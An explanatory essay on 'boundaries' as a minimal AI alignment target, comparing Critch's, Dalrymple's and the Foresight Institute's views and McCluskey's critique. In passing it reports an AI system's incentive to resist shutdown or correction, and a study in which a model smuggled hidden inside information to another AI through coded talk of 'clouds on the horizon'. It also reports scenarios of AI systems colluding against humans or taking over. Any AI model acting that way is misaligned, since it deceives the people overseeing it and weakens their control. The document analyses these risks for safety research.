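# Respecting boundaries instead of sharing values as a minimal target for AI alignment

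## What the proposal says and what it is set against

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act in ways that are good, or at least safe, for people. Researchers need a target, a description of a safe system that they can train towards and test against. The usual target is a system whose goals match human values. Since 2022 a small group of researchers has argued for a more modest target, a system that stays out of the domains that belong to others (their bodies, minds, homes, organisations and computers) unless they let it in.

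Proponents of boundaries as a minimal alignment target think people would survive and go on running their own lives alongside a far more capable AI that respected their boundaries, even if it didn't share their values. Its goal might mean nothing to them, such as computing more digits of some constant, but it would never enter their homes, touch their bodies, log in to their accounts or tamper with their thinking without permission. The alternative is an equally capable AI that wants what people want, and so cares whether their children thrive and acts to help them. To build that AI, engineers need an account of what people value, whereas a system that respects boundaries requires an account of where a person's home, body, accounts and mind begin, and of what counts as permission to enter. Proponents think the account of boundaries is shorter and less open to dispute.

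### Value alignment and corrigibility

*Value alignment* means making an AI system's goals match what humans value. The first problem, which comes before any engineering, is whose values to use. *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann 2024, an updated edition of a book she wrote with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson) starts from disagreement: some people want to tend a garden, some to explore new worlds, some to pursue knowledge, and future participants with artificial minds may want things that humans find alien. An AI system that acts on "human values" has to act on somebody's values or a blend of them, and choosing the blend is a political decision.

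Values also change, partly under the influence of others. Bayes' theorem is a widely accepted standard for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, but there is no such standard for how wants should change. A system that aims to satisfy people's preferences can therefore succeed by changing those preferences, and the aim itself gives no way to distinguish legitimate influence (perhaps a good teacher's) from manipulation.

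Values are also hard to write down. David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, addressed this problem in a 2022 draft plan, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He acknowledged that people have no formal specification of their wishes in their heads, and that they judge formal statements badly even when these are only a few hundred lines long. But he argued that informal judgement is no better, since it varies between people, within one person, and between scenarios that ought to get the same verdict. He therefore set aside *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want after learning more and thinking for longer, and looked for a formal property that would rule out some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones.

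Today's chatbots reduce this last difficulty, because training on text gives them a usable sense of what people approve of without anyone writing the values down. But some of it remains, because Dalrymple wanted proof that a system will do what it must, and nobody can prove that without a written statement of what it must do.

The other usual target is *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to let humans correct, change or shut it down. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues used this name for the problem of building such a system. A corrigible system doesn't need the right goals from the start, because people can notice mistakes and fix them. But a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist being changed or shut down, because the goal would then go unmet. Corrigibility also leaves open who the operators are and what they will do with a powerful system that obeys them.

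Dalrymple placed his own proposal between human values and corrigibility. In a January 2023 comment, which that year's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* reproduces, he named "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" as his favourite target. He thought it much less ambitious and idiosyncratic than human values, and "nowhere near as anti-natural or buck-passing as corrigibility". "Anti-natural" presumably refers to an AI's reason to resist correction, and "buck-passing" to the way obedience leaves every hard question to the operators.

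Respecting boundaries overlaps a little with corrigibility. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher who did the most to develop the theory of boundaries, has pointed out that a corrigible AI must not meddle with a person's thinking about whether to correct it, and that this amounts to respecting a boundary around that person's power to decide. But corrigibility also requires an AI system to open a boundary of its own so that people can change its goals, and a rule about other agents' boundaries gives it no reason to do so. If the rule protects AI systems as well as people, it might even forbid operators to shut down an AI system without its consent.

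### Four things people call a boundary

In this debate, a boundary is what separates the inside of a person, group or system from the outside, so that influence passes only through certain channels. *Acausal normalcy* (Critch, 2023) gives as examples a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. The list mixes several kinds of thing, and the example of an ordinary house is enough to distinguish them.

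The walls of a house are a physical boundary, or more generally a causal one, because what happens in the street has little effect on the living room except through the door, the windows and a few pipes and wires. This separation exists whether or not anyone approves of it, and an observer could detect it with instruments. The law of trespass creates a different sort of boundary, a right, which stays in force when the door is open and depends on a deed or lease that no instrument would detect. If the door has an electronic lock, there is also an access permission, and the lock checks only the code. Social norms are another boundary, and they lead neighbours to knock before coming in, even if they have a key, and not to read the letters on the kitchen table.

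The four kinds of boundary usually coincide, which is why one word covers them all, but they can easily differ. The smell of a neighbour's cooking passes through the walls and wrongs nobody. A burglar with a copied code can open the lock but still breaks the law. A phone scammer can get at a resident's mind and bank account without going near the walls, the lock or the lease. The most important case for software is an AI agent that finds an administrator's password in a shared folder. The password gives the agent access to the computer, even though the owner has not agreed to it.

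Computer scientists have worked on this mismatch for decades. Their remedy is the *principle of least authority*, which gives whoever receives a request only the rights that the request requires. Duettmann (2023), in *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches*, illustrates it with a courier taking a birthday present to your father. You could give the courier free access to your house, or you could hand over the parcel. A courier who holds only the parcel can at worst lose or damage it. In an *object-capability* system, the kind of software design that Duettmann and Miller favour, a program can use a resource only if it holds an unforgeable reference to that resource, so passing on the reference also grants the permission. This technique brings the permissions closer to what the owner meant, but the owner still has to decide what to hand over, and it doesn't protect an owner who hands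 over too much.

Critch wants the causal sense to be the basic one. He has written that he does not mean just any constraint or social norm by a boundary, and he treats boundaries as features of the world that different observers could agree on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is deep controversy over whether talk of boundaries reflects the structure of the world or comes from our minds or collective conventions. This matters for alignment because an AI system could in principle find causal boundaries by measurement, but for legal or customary ones somebody has to tell it which laws and whose customs to use, which brings back much of the disagreement that made value alignment hard.

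### Respecting a boundary and protecting one

To respect a boundary is not to cross it without the consent of whoever is inside. Critch contrasts "You should get my consent before entering my home" with advice to keep up with each season's fashions. Many people feel that the first rule matters more, and he thinks this is because it concerns a boundary. To protect a boundary is to act to stop others from crossing it, which is much harder. A switched-off machine respects every boundary, but a protector has to watch for intruders, judge who is intruding on whom, and be strong enough to stop them. *Protecting agent boundaries*, a January 2024 post, gives examples that include AI assistants that filter manipulative messages, help the police predict and prevent crime, and shield a person from physical threats, as well as faster vaccines and stronger encryption. Crime prediction, unlike encryption,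 gives some people power over others.

A protector can also do harm by being too zealous. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a dialogue published in 2024, Dalrymple gives the example of a patient who agrees to have a tumour cut out. An AI system that guards skin against blades but does not account for consent would stop the operation. It lacks a *boundary protocol*, a procedure, such as asking and agreeing, by which one party may cross another's boundary without violating it.

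Moral philosophers drew a similar distinction long before anyone applied it to AI. A *negative right* is a claim that others refrain from something, such as hitting you or taking your things, while a *positive right* is a claim that they provide something, such as food or schooling. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treated negative rights as "side constraints", which forbid certain acts whatever goal a person is pursuing and set no goal of their own. He contrasted this with a view that makes preventing rights violations a goal. Suppose a mob, enraged by a crime, will kill and burn unless the authorities punish a man they know to be innocent. An official whose goal is to minimize rights violations should punish him, but one who accepts side constraints may not, even though more people will suffer. Nozick also described a boundary around each person in moral space, and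 asked whether others might cross it if they paid compensation.

An AI system that respects boundaries is under side constraints and can have any further goal. If its goal is instead to protect boundaries, it may have reason to violate one person's boundaries to stop a mob from violating many others'. The compiler of the 2023 digest of posts on boundaries met this problem in the comments, when someone brought up killing Hitler in 1940. The compiler replied that the theory perhaps needs a rule to minimise net violations, then noted with some distaste that this was close to utilitarianism. Nozick's solution was a "night-watchman state", which guards citizens against force, theft and fraud and is itself bound by the constraints it enforces. Dalrymple has borrowed the phrase for the AI he proposes. But Nozick could leave judges and juries to decide what counts as force or fraud in a given case,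 while the builders of an AI system have to build that judgement into the system somehow.

### Three claims

The case for respecting boundaries as a minimal target depends on three claims, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

The first is that if capable AI systems respect boundaries, people will survive and stay free, whatever other goals the systems have. The strongest version comes from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with emerging technologies. Duettmann, Miller and Peterson hold that in a world of voluntary dealings people need not worry about AI systems' goals, provided that computers are secure and power is spread widely enough that no single agent can overpower all the others together.

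Dalrymple makes a weaker claim about a stronger kind of AI, one that protects boundaries as well as respecting them. His 2022 draft, which he has since largely replaced, calls this claim the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*. It holds that there is some set of features of the world's future course, which humans can understand, such that keeping them all near zero makes existential catastrophe unlikely and is feasible with technology within reach. Boundary violations are his leading candidate for these features. *Safety First*, a post explaining the hypothesis, separates avoiding disaster from getting everything we want and suggests that the first may be achievable alone. In the 2024 dialogue, Dalrymple agreed that protecting boundaries would cover a lot of safety, but that a short list of other things, including clean air and clean water, would probably need to be specified separately.

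The hardest case for the first claim is an AI system that harms people by leaving them alone. A commenter on the compilation imagined AI that automates the whole economy, waits until humans can no longer run their civilisation, and then stops maintaining the machines. Everybody dies, although the AI has entered nobody's house and touched nobody's body. The compiler replied that if the AI had promised its support, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, and so a violation. This may be right, but it defends the claim only where there was a promise, and it stretches the word "boundary" far beyond physical boundaries such as walls and skin.

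The second claim, made mainly by Critch, is that boundaries are easier to specify than human values. He believes that the principles for respecting boundaries are not specific to humans and are simple enough to apply across species and scales of organisation, from cells to states. He also argues that observers can detect a boundary by measuring how much information flows across it, whereas they can only infer a preference from behaviour. Dalrymple also relies on this claim. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality*, a 2023 post on his views that he endorsed, takes its title from the start-up term "minimum viable product".

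The doubtful part is consent, which Critch's definition of respect depends on. Measuring information flow might show where a person's skin is, but not whether the person had agreed to surgery. In the 2024 dialogue, Dalrymple credited Critch with the mathematics of boundaries but said he did not see how to fill in the mathematics of boundary protocols. Duettmann had listed the same gap as an open question the year before. So the idea had a formal definition of where a boundary lies, but not yet of when one may cross it.

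The third claim is that developers can get AI systems to respect boundaries and to go on doing so. None of these writers takes this for granted. Critch's 2023 essay is about norms that distant civilisations might converge on by reasoning about one another, without any contact. He thinks respect for boundaries is probably one of these norms, but he strongly suspects that the norms are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them on their own. Duettmann is a little more hopeful, and suggests that if respect for boundaries makes sense to very different kinds of intelligence, people may be able to help AI systems find and observe the boundaries that humans care about. Dalrymple would rather use a method that doesn't require an AI system to respect boundaries or care about humans. He proposes to keep very capable systems confined, to take from them only plans for bounded tasks,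 and to use a plan only after verifying that it violates no human boundaries.

Value alignment also needs a version of the third claim, since a system that has learned the wrong thing, or that behaves well only during testing, is equally dangerous under either target. A shorter specification would make testing easier because there would be less to check, but it would not by itself make a system care about meeting the specification. An AI system that has no use for humans and respects their boundaries only as a rule may have more reason to look for a way around the rule than one that wishes them well.

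## The Foresight Institute's case for voluntary cooperation

*Gaming the Future* makes the boldest claim about boundaries, that people could stop worrying about what AI systems want. Its authors all have a stake in the technology. Duettmann runs the Foresight Institute, Miller works at the software company Agoric, and Peterson co-founded the institute. They first published the book on Substack. In October 2024 Duettmann began posting a simplified edition on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the debate about alignment takes place, partly to give context for Foresight's AI grants.

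The book turns to AI late, after chapters on trade, contracts, weapons and computer security. The authors want to show that people already have a way of handling agents with clashing goals before asking whether it could extend to AI systems.

### Moves that nobody has a reason to fight

The Foresight Institute's *Skim the Manual*, the chapter that sets out the theory, begins with a chart of possible futures for two people, with today's world at the centre. Alice prefers futures higher on the chart, and Bob prefers futures further right. Suppose Alice finds a future to the upper left that would make her vastly better off and Bob somewhat worse off. Someone who wanted to maximise total welfare might choose it. *Skim the Manual* rejects it because Bob will resist, Alice knows he will, and Bob knows that she knows, so each has a reason to strike first. The chapter calls this a *Hobbesian trap*,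 a conflict that breaks out because both sides expect it.

Futures to the upper right don't have this problem. A future is *Pareto-preferred* to the present if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the present, so Alice and Bob can move there without either forcing the other. Bob may still turn down a deal out of envy if it favours Alice too much, but then they stay where they are.

The authors think this reasoning would hold for minds very unlike ours. To say that Alice gains more than Bob loses, you need a common scale for their welfare, and there may not be one for a person and an AI system. But each still ranks possible futures, and their choices reveal that ranking, which is enough to apply a rule of making only changes that nobody objects to.

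The Foresight Institute extends its argument from the chart to a whole society by assuming that people tend to agree only to what they expect to benefit from. If so, voluntary interactions should leave each party better off by its own standards, and a civilization that consists mostly of such interactions should drift towards futures that nearly everyone prefers. Duettmann calls this a rule of thumb, which seems right, because people sometimes agree to deals that harm them, and a deal that suits both parties may hurt a neighbour who had no say in it. The Institute partly addresses the harm to neighbours with what it calls *voluntary independence*. Most people have never heard of one another and most of what they do has no strong connection, so billions of separate deals can go ahead side by side. That is plausible for a grocery order but much less so for a coal plant, and as an actor grows,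 fewer of its deals concern only the parties to them.

The Foresight Institute's main evidence that the rule works is historical. Around 1820, nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day, and by 2015 only one in ten did. In prehistoric and stateless societies, violence killed from under 5% to about 60% of people, whereas international violence caused 0.04% of the world's deaths in 2007. The comparison of violence makes the present look safer than it is, because the 2007 figure leaves out ordinary murders. The original text also mentions a warning that the long peace since 1945 may be only a gap between major wars, and Duettmann's revised version, *Skim the Manual* (2025), concedes that the decline in violence has been imperfect, "especially more recently". Even if the trend is real, its cause is open to dispute. Steven Pinker, whose history of violence the original text cites, gives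 much of the credit to states that monopolised force, and states police people whether or not they have agreed to it.

Their other argument from history is about knowledge. The essayist Leonard Read pointed out that nobody knows how to make a pencil from scratch, yet thousands of strangers who speak different languages make pencils together. Prices, contracts and standard services let each of them use what the others know without learning it. The authors conclude that civilization is already a kind of superintelligence, since it solves problems that none of its members could, and that it is roughly aligned with human interests because it increasingly relies on consent. So they would rather admit AI systems to this arrangement than build one AI to replace it.

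### What "voluntary" means

Duettmann defines a voluntary action as one that "only depends on a player's internal logic". For humans this means free consent. The definition also covers software, because in a well-designed program one component can send another a request but can't directly alter its contents. The receiving component responds according to its own code.

Duettmann's 2023 post *Boundaries-based security and AI safety approaches* reframed AI alignment as a problem of secure cooperation between humans and AI systems. She compared three existing practices. Norms against violence protect people's bodies, informed consent protects their minds, and walls between software components protect programs. She then connected these to Critch's idea of respecting a boundary, which means influencing what is inside only through channels that whoever is inside it has opened. This is close to her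 own definition of a voluntary action.

She also pointed out an affinity with Dalrymple, who describes his modest aim as "to depessimize", a word the book also uses. Because people and programs already rely on boundaries, Duettmann had "some hope" that more advanced AI systems could too. But a software component leaves its neighbour's data alone because the programming language or operating system gives it no way to access them, so this precedent supports enforcing boundaries on AI systems more than expecting them to respect boundaries voluntarily.

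A more basic difficulty is that the definition also fits a man who hands his wallet to a robber. He acts on his own internal logic, since he weighs the wallet against his life and chooses sensibly. To call this involuntary, we have to say that the robber had no right to force that choice on him, which requires a prior account of what each of them is entitled to. *Iterate the Game*, the Foresight Institute's closing chapter, accepts this. It says that voluntarism "doesn't give us a framework of rights" and that the word's meaning emerges from negotiation. It treats a person's control over their own body as no longer negotiable, but expects people to have to negotiate over much else, such as who owns resources in space.

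So some of the disagreement about values becomes disagreement about rights. That may be easier to manage, because two farmers can agree on where one field ends and the other begins without agreeing on what to grow. The authors explain how such agreements come about using the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an option that each side expects the other to notice and settle on. Two armies that want to stop fighting may settle on a river as the border, even though neither thinks it ideal. Likewise, neither political faction in the United States thinks the Constitution is ideal, but both fear what a convention to rewrite it might produce. The authors think voluntary interaction is becoming such a focal point, and a party that makes an exception for itself weakens a rule that also protects it.

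### Two reasons not to build a single aligned AI

The rival plan is to build one supremely capable AI system and give it good values. *Welcome New Players*, the Foresight Institute's chapter on AI, uses the term *AGI singleton* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) for a system that displaces human civilization and dominates the world. The chapter raises two objections to trying to build a benevolent one.

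One problem with aligning AI to values is deciding whose values to use. The authors add that values change, and they draw on evolution to explain why. Caring for children began as a means of passing on genes, but parents now care about their children for the children's own sake. Other means could become ends in the same way, and an economy with finer specialisation keeps producing new means. A list of everything that people and AI systems value today would therefore soon be out of date. The authors also fear that the technology will arrive before anyone has a satisfying answer to whose values to use, and that its builders would then ignore the goals of many people.

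This is a strong objection to an AI that pursues a detailed picture of the good life. It is a weaker one to an AI that only keeps the peace, like Dalrymple's night-watchman, because its builders would need agreement on little more than the rules Foresight itself wants.

The other objection is that trying to build a singleton could provoke a nuclear attack, whatever the AI's values. Several countries have nuclear weapons, and if one of them comes to believe that a rival will soon control a system capable of taking over the world, it has an interest in destroying that rival first. A sincere promise that the system will be kind to everyone doesn't help, because the threatened government would have to believe the promise and also accept a permanent loss of power. The danger exists even if such a system is impossible to build, as long as enough people think it is possible. The Foresight Institute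 argues more generally that people fight any process that threatens interests they already hold, so a project to build a singleton creates danger long before it succeeds.

This seems to me the better of the two objections.

This argument also applies to more cases than the authors discuss. A country whose automated industry and army were growing several times faster than anyone else's would alarm its rivals just as much, even if its government had no plan to build a singleton. The authors try to limit the problem by separating competition in intelligence from the violent use of intelligence. Companies that race to offer better AI services benefit their customers, and a firm can drop out, whereas nobody can ignore an arms race. But this distinction reassures rivals only if they can tell from the outside which kind of race is under way.

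### The kernel, the Constitution and the employer

To show how a framework could hold agents together without giving them a common goal, the authors turn to three models.

The first comes from operating systems. A *kernel* is the core program that controls what all other programs may do, and seL4 is a very small one whose developers have mathematically proved that its code matches its specification. Each program that runs on top of it does a narrow job. The kernel has no information about those jobs and enforces only a few simple rules about which program may use what. The authors say that courts and property law similarly let bakers and surgeons work together without settling questions about bread or surgery. They recommend designing "a system that never has to come to an agreement about any one thing".

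The analogy breaks down because programs can't rewrite a sound kernel, whereas the members of a society write its laws, enforce them and sometimes overthrow them. James Madison had this difficulty in mind when he wrote in the *Federalist Papers* that if men were angels, no government would be necessary, and that a government must control the governed and then itself. The US Constitution gives each official limited powers and sets institutions against one another. This makes government slow, which the Foresight Institute counts as a benefit. The institute sees the framers as having faced an alignment problem. Large institutions had oppressed people throughout history, so the framers tried to prevent tyranny rather than design a perfect government.

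The comparison is a good one. The authors acknowledge that decisions have been moving from the states to the federal level, and that in 2020 the United States had 35 active states of emergency, which the president renewed every year. If checks and balances wear down over two centuries among politicians of similar ability, they could wear down much faster among AI systems whose abilities change from month to month.

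The third model is the relation between a *principal*, who asks for something, and an *agent*, who does it. The authors set out a table of six techniques that a principal can use to keep an agent in line. Take a shop owner who hires a bookkeeper:

- select the agent (check references);
- inspect its internals (hard with a person, but possible to some degree with software);
- allow only certain actions (give access to the ledger but not the safe);
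- explain the request;
- reward cooperation (pay a salary worth keeping);
- monitor the effects (audit the books).

No single technique is enough. Limiting access doesn't stop a bookkeeper from falsifying the ledger, so the owner must also ask whether the bookkeeper would gain by doing so. The Foresight Institute argues that combining several techniques that can each fail can make a much stronger system, and that this reasoning applies however intelligent the agent is.

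They then identify where voluntary cooperation may not work with AI systems. No contract covers every situation, and among humans, culture fills the gaps. People feel shame, expect others to judge them, and can't fake their feelings very well. AI systems may have none of these limits. They describe a study by De Witt and colleagues in which an AI system had to give general investment advice without revealing bad inside information about Microsoft. It was allowed to talk about the weather. When asked about Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. This meant nothing to human observers, but a second AI system worked out the hidden tip and used it to suggest an investment decision. They describe as "frightening" an agent with an unlimited ability to fake. Their worry gives some support to the case for shared values, because an agent that cares about its principal would fill the gaps in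 a contract without anyone having to catch it cheating.

### "We need not worry about their goal structure"

The chapter's central claim is about a *multipolar* world, one in which no single agent can overpower all the others together. If AI systems in such a world deal with everyone else only by consent, the authors say, "we need not worry about their goal structure." Critics often fear that almost any capable AI system will want to stay in existence and acquire resources. The authors reply that such drives do no harm if the system can satisfy them only by voluntary cooperation. For example, an AI that wants more land has to buy it from someone willing to sell.

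Stated this way, the claim is nearly true by definition. If no AI system can do anything to people without their consent, then an AI system's goals can hurt them only through deals they accept, deals among others that affect them, or neglect. The hard part is creating and maintaining such a world, and the authors name three conditions for doing so.

The first is computer security "that is independent of the intelligence of the attacker". A mathematical proof that a program never releases a file without permission holds against attackers of any intelligence, as long as the proof's assumptions are true. Kernels like seL4 show that engineers can prove such properties for small programs. Attackers would then target the assumptions, since a proof about software doesn't cover a faulty chip or an employee who gives away a password. Duettmann therefore asks for security at every level, from hardware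 up to the user interface, which means replacing most of the software now in use. She looks to cryptocurrency systems as a proving ground because thieves attack them constantly and insecure ones fail quickly.

The second is protection against physical attack. The authors propose an "active shield" of watchers who also watch one another, and they want any machines that can act in the physical world to be able to check each other. Duettmann gives smartphone cameras, which let citizens record the police, as an early example of two-way surveillance. She admits that such systems "are hard to envision". They would also reduce privacy, because a shield that detects every secret weapon has to see into many private places. She hopes cryptography can limit what the watchers learn.

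The third is about size. If one agent becomes nearly as large as the rest of the world combined, it no longer has a reason to keep to voluntary dealings, and the focal point collapses. The authors want more than a balance in which everyone watches everyone else. They admire the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which made outside powers guarantors of the Holy Roman Empire's constitution and obliged them to help an injured party. In such a system, anyone who tries to grab power faces a coalition.

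An AI system's goals still matter to every one of these conditions. Unlike a system that wishes people well, one that wants resources badly enough will look for flaws in the hardware, gaps in the surveillance and partners for a takeover. The Foresight Institute responds that a small player benefits more from upholding the framework than from attacking it. It also thinks people would have something to offer more capable AI systems because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by specialising and trading. Its closing chapter sets the standard that future intelligences must expect to do better by using the arrangements than by trying to overthrow them. That standard is demanding, and whether it can be met depends on how strong the AI systems are compared with everyone else.

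### McCluskey's objection that the AIs will cooperate too well

The blogger Peter McCluskey, who writes as Bayesian Investor, criticizes the book in detail in *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022). He thinks Foresight is too optimistic that a variety of AI systems will reproduce the checks and balances of the US Constitution. Those checks work because politicians have a limited ability to collude. AI systems might exchange pieces of their internal representations instead of words, negotiate in seconds what takes people weeks, and read each other's code to see whether a promise is sincere. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that AGIs with different goals could use such methods to divide up the future and then act as one. McCluskey writes that the AGIs' dealings with each other might be perfectly voluntary, but that to humans the AGIs might look like "an unchecked government that has little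 need for humans". He expects the truth to lie somewhere between Yudkowsky and Foresight, and finds it "fairly scary" that he can't tell where.

The objection concerns the third condition, which assumes that we can count agents. A thousand AI systems, each with a thousandth of the world's power, satisfy that condition until they reach an agreement that leaves people out. Foresight can't hope that AI systems will be bad at forming coalitions, because it relies on coalitions to stop any single system from taking over.

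McCluskey uses cats to show what can happen to a group that is weak at cooperating. Cats are remarkably good at getting humans to feed them, stroke them and pay for their medical care. But humans coordinate with one another and with vets to spay cats, and cats cannot influence that decision. The Amish are a closer comparison because they are people. They credibly promise not to sue, which gets them lower medical fees. But they have given up forming groups of more than a few hundred, so they struggle to keep a style of medical care that suits small communities while everyone around them moves to large bureaucracies. They are thriving in North America but could not perpetuate their culture in Europe. A human minority in a society where AI systems make most of the decisions might be no more secure.

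The current version of the Foresight Institute chapter grants part of this. It cites research by Critch and colleagues suggesting that agents that can examine each other's source code might cooperate where we would normally expect them not to. The chapter describes this as very promising for new institutions, but adds that people should be vigilant in case AI agents start "out-cooperating humans" because they are better able to make binding commitments. It says little about how to prevent this, beyond strengthening the human side with better tools.

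Because the book gives little advice on preventing collusion, McCluskey turns to Eric Drexler, a researcher whose work the book also draws on. Drexler would have several different AI systems compete to propose answers and have others criticise the proposals, so that any one critic could expose a conspiracy. He would use fixed copies with no memory of earlier tasks and tell each only what its task requires. McCluskey thinks the burden of these measures is bearable but doubts that a typical developer would accept it without pressure. He gives Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution with the help of superintelligent advice.

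He also questions what counts as voluntary. Some Amish communities object to bright colours on their buggies, and governments want to require orange safety triangles. Whether the requirement violates anyone's consent seems to depend on whether roads are property or a commons, and the principle of voluntary interaction doesn't determine which they are. Waste heat is a more serious case. Every computer gives it off, and today it hardly matters. If the population of AI systems grew large enough, their heat would raise the Earth's temperature until it restricted biological life, even if each system had dealt honestly with everyone it met. All of humanity would then be harmed by deals it had no say in. Foresight could answer that people have a right to a habitable planet and that the heat violates it, but somebody would have to get that right recognised before the AI systems were strong enough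 to ignore it.

One of McCluskey's criticisms weakens the case against a singleton. Foresight suggests that a single shared goal would bring back the failures of Soviet central planning. He replies that a system with one goal can still contain many competing strategies and world models. Companies that pay their staff in shares give them a common goal, and if anything these companies plan less centrally because they trust their employees more. He also doesn't consider dictatorship the worst outcome, and would much rather live under an AI dictator that accurately reflected Vladimir Putin's goals than be dead.

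McCluskey attributes much of the disagreement to how large a gap each side imagines. Foresight has in mind the inequalities of power typical among humans, while Yudkowsky has in mind something closer to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. "Chimpanzees are not helped much by a better balance of power among humans," McCluskey writes. He still considers Foresight's institutions clearly valuable, even if incomplete. They would have the best chance of taking hold if AI systems stayed close to human ability for some years.

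Nathan Helm-Burger, commenting on the 2025 version of Duettmann's chapter, thought better systems of voluntary contracts might be humanity's best hope. But he thought their weak point was that a huge number of very different parties would have to agree before AI becomes too dangerous. He suggested having language models explain a proposed agreement to nearly everyone on Earth in individual conversations.

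## Andrew Critch's case for boundaries as the basis of bargaining and safety

Writers at the Foresight Institute came to boundaries through trade and computer security, while Andrew Critch came to them through a gap he saw in game theory, the mathematics of agents whose results depend on one another's choices. He made his case in the four-post *«Boundaries» Sequence*, published between July and December 2022. He wanted to follow that missing idea from game theory, through some problems he saw in effective altruism (a movement to find the most useful ways of doing good), to gaps in AI alignment and finally to the risk of human extinction.

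Economists usually describe an agent by what it believes and what it wants. Critch objects that this leaves out the boundary between the agent and the rest of the world, which every living thing has to maintain to stay alive. Cells rebuild their membranes, skin heals, families mend fences, network administrators update firewalls and states guard their borders.

Critch says that he doesn't mean just any social norm by "boundary", but he also applied the word to work-life balance and office romances. A reader asked where the "membrane" was in work-life balance and suggested separating social boundaries, which resemble preferences, from physical and informational ones. This distinction seems right. An employee's rule against answering email after six exists only because she and her colleagues treat it as a rule, so Critch's strongest claims, which concern what outside observers can detect, don't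 apply to it.

### A place to walk away to

Game theorists look for *equilibria*, situations in which no player gains by changing course alone. When the same people deal with each other repeatedly, there are usually many equilibria. Two flatmates might take turns to clean the kitchen, or one might clean three weeks in four, and either pattern can last if each expects the other to retaliate for slacking. The folk theorems show that, among patient players, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if it leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on them. Finding the equilibria therefore gives little idea of which outcome will happen or which one should.

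Bargaining theorists try to pick one outcome. The best-known method, which John Nash proposed in 1950, chooses the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over a *disagreement point*, which is what each party is left with if negotiations fail. Another standard method, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, also needs a disagreement point. This point also sets the zero for measuring gains and losses. Utility, the number economists use for how much an agent wants an outcome, has a conventional zero, like the Celsius scale, so an agent's preferences alone don't determine the level below which it is losing.

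Suppose A and B can make 100 together, and each cares only about their own money. If both would get nothing without a deal, the fallbacks are (0, 0). Nash's method gives them 50 each, because 50 × 50 = 2,500 is the largest possible product of their gains. Now suppose B can do 40 worth of damage to A if there is no deal, say by burning A's barn, at no cost to himself. The fallbacks become (−40, 0). An even split now gives gains of 90 and 50, with a product of 4,500. If A takes 30 and B takes 70, each gains 70 and the product is 4,900, which is the maximum. So B gets 20 more at A's expense because he is able to burn the barn, even though he doesn't burn it.

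In general, A's share is 50 plus half the difference between A's fallback and B's. Critch objects that bargaining theorists treat these fallbacks as constants, when in real life they depend on what happens during the talks. If B makes an unacceptable threat, A might go to the police instead of going home, which makes B's fallback worse as well. If an arrest would leave B at −40, both fallbacks are −40 and the split returns to 50 each. Nash wrote about this limitation in 1953.

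A fallback stays constant only if something protects it from the negotiation. Critch says that for many people, their home does this. If B cannot get at A's barn, the fallbacks return to (0, 0) without A needing the ability to hurt B. He thinks this explains why some ordinary norms are useful, such as minding your own business, not threatening to attack people, and letting people do as they like in private. These norms give everyone the same simple fallback, "go home and do your own thing". He proposes that theorists look for the disagreement point in any negotiation by asking which protections already exist when it starts.

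This explains what boundaries do for people who have them, but it gives a stronger party no reason to respect a boundary that is not yet secure. If A's barn is unguarded, the existing protections put A at −40, and Critch's method would start the bargaining there. He regards wars as high-stakes negotiations between states in which the boundaries change. One reader suggested that conflicts escalate in stages: when the parties can't reach a deal without crossing a boundary, they fall back to a tighter, less comfortable one and bargain again from there. If so, a boundary sets the starting point only while both sides would rather bargain than push it back.

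The *coco* value (short for cooperative-competitive), a bargaining method proposed by Adam and Ehud Kalai, does not need a constant disagreement point. It gives each party half of the most they could make together, then adjusts for who would come out ahead if they fought. It assumes that the parties can pay each other in something like money, and that each extra unit is worth about the same to them. Critch mentions this assumption as a problem, and a commenter doubted that it would hold for superintelligent systems dividing the resources of the cosmos. In the barn example, the coco value gives A 30, the same as Nash's method does when the barn is exposed. It solves the technical problem of a changing disagreement point but still rewards B for being dangerous, so A needs a boundary under either method.

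Respecting boundaries has another limit when people bargain with a very capable AI system. Suppose the AI respects every boundary, so that people's fallback stays at 0, but it could make 90 of the joint 100 without them. Nash's method then gives people 5 and the AI 95. If the AI could make all 100 alone, people would get nothing beyond what they already have. A secure boundary protects them from extortion, but if they have little to offer, how well they live depends almost entirely on what is behind it. Someone with a farm has a decent fallback, but someone with a flat and a job that the AI can do has a poor one.

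### Why boundaries come before preferences

Critch avoids phrases such as "the humans prefer that this boundary be respected" because he wants to treat boundaries as "more fundamental" than preferences. One reason is that different observers can agree about boundaries. *Mutual information* measures, in bits, how much you learn about one thing by observing another. If the curtains are drawn and the walls are thick, someone in the street learns close to zero bits about what the family inside is having for dinner. Even observers who hate each other would get roughly the same figure from the same data. They could easily disagree about what the family wants for dinner, because they would have to interpret its behaviour. A family that eats rice every night may love rice or may be short of money.

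He applies this to *AI boxing*, which means confining an AI system so that it can affect the outside world only through a few chosen channels. Some people have argued that a properly aligned AI would not need a box because it would know to stay where its makers preferred it to be. Critch advises researchers to "define boundaries in terms of information flow, not preferences." Engineers can list the cables, screens and people through which information leaves a machine and measure the traffic, but they can't yet look up the machine's preferences.

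Critch gave another reason in the discussion of *Acausal normalcy*. Wei Dai had asked why advanced civilisations would settle on norms at all, when each could work out its values, encode them as a utility function, and merge it with everybody else's. Critch replied that merging itself opens a boundary, which is risky. Before agreeing, a civilisation has to decide whether to merge, with whom, and by what formula, and it has to guard against partners that exaggerate their preferences to exploit the formula.

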